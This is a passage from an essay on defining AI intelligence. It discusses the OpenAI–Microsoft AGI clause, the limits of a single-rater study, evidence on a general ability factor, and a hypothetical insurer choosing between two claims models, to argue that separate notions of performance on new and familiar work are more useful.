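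Those questions have had commercial consequences. Public reporting suggests that under the 2019 partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would initially decide whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any such declaration, and that some of Microsoft's rights would last until AGI was reached. In April 2026 they changed the payment terms so they no longer depended on technological milestones.

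One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. Its verdict on learning efficiency also needs revisiting, because it relied on a best competition score of 24% on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on the newer benchmark in one harness. The paper's point that one system can pass under one definition and fail under another still holds.

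Splitting intelligence into separate concepts has drawbacks. Chen warns that using one word for two concepts leads to misunderstandings, and a developer can advertise whichever result is most flattering. There is also some evidence against separating the abilities. After equal practice, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the scores that Zhang and colleagues collected. But their tests were mostly multiple-choice, their models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the factor was this dominant only after they had equalised preparation. The effect of equalising preparation suggests distinguishing a model's potential from its preparation, even if potential itself needs no further division.

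Suppose we also know how many examples Ash and Birch each need to reach 80% on a new kind of claim. An insurer would then learn the following from the three approaches.

| Approach | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure in the definition | Less intelligent, by an amount that depends on the unit | More intelligent |
| Exposure beside the score | 80%, after 100,000 claims | 80%, after 1,000 claims |
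| Several notions | Familiar claims 80%, new claims 40%, 500 examples to learn a new kind | Familiar claims 80%, new claims 70%, 50 examples to learn a new kind |

Separate notions best serve the purpose in the first premise, because they measure success on new work directly instead of estimating it from the training history. An insurer with fixed policies can use the first figure, and one with changing policies can use the other two. Exposure still matters, mainly for choosing the test and interpreting the result, since nobody can tell which claims are new to a model without knowing something about what it was trained on. The four premises justify that use, but they don't establish that a system becomes less intelligent by learning more.
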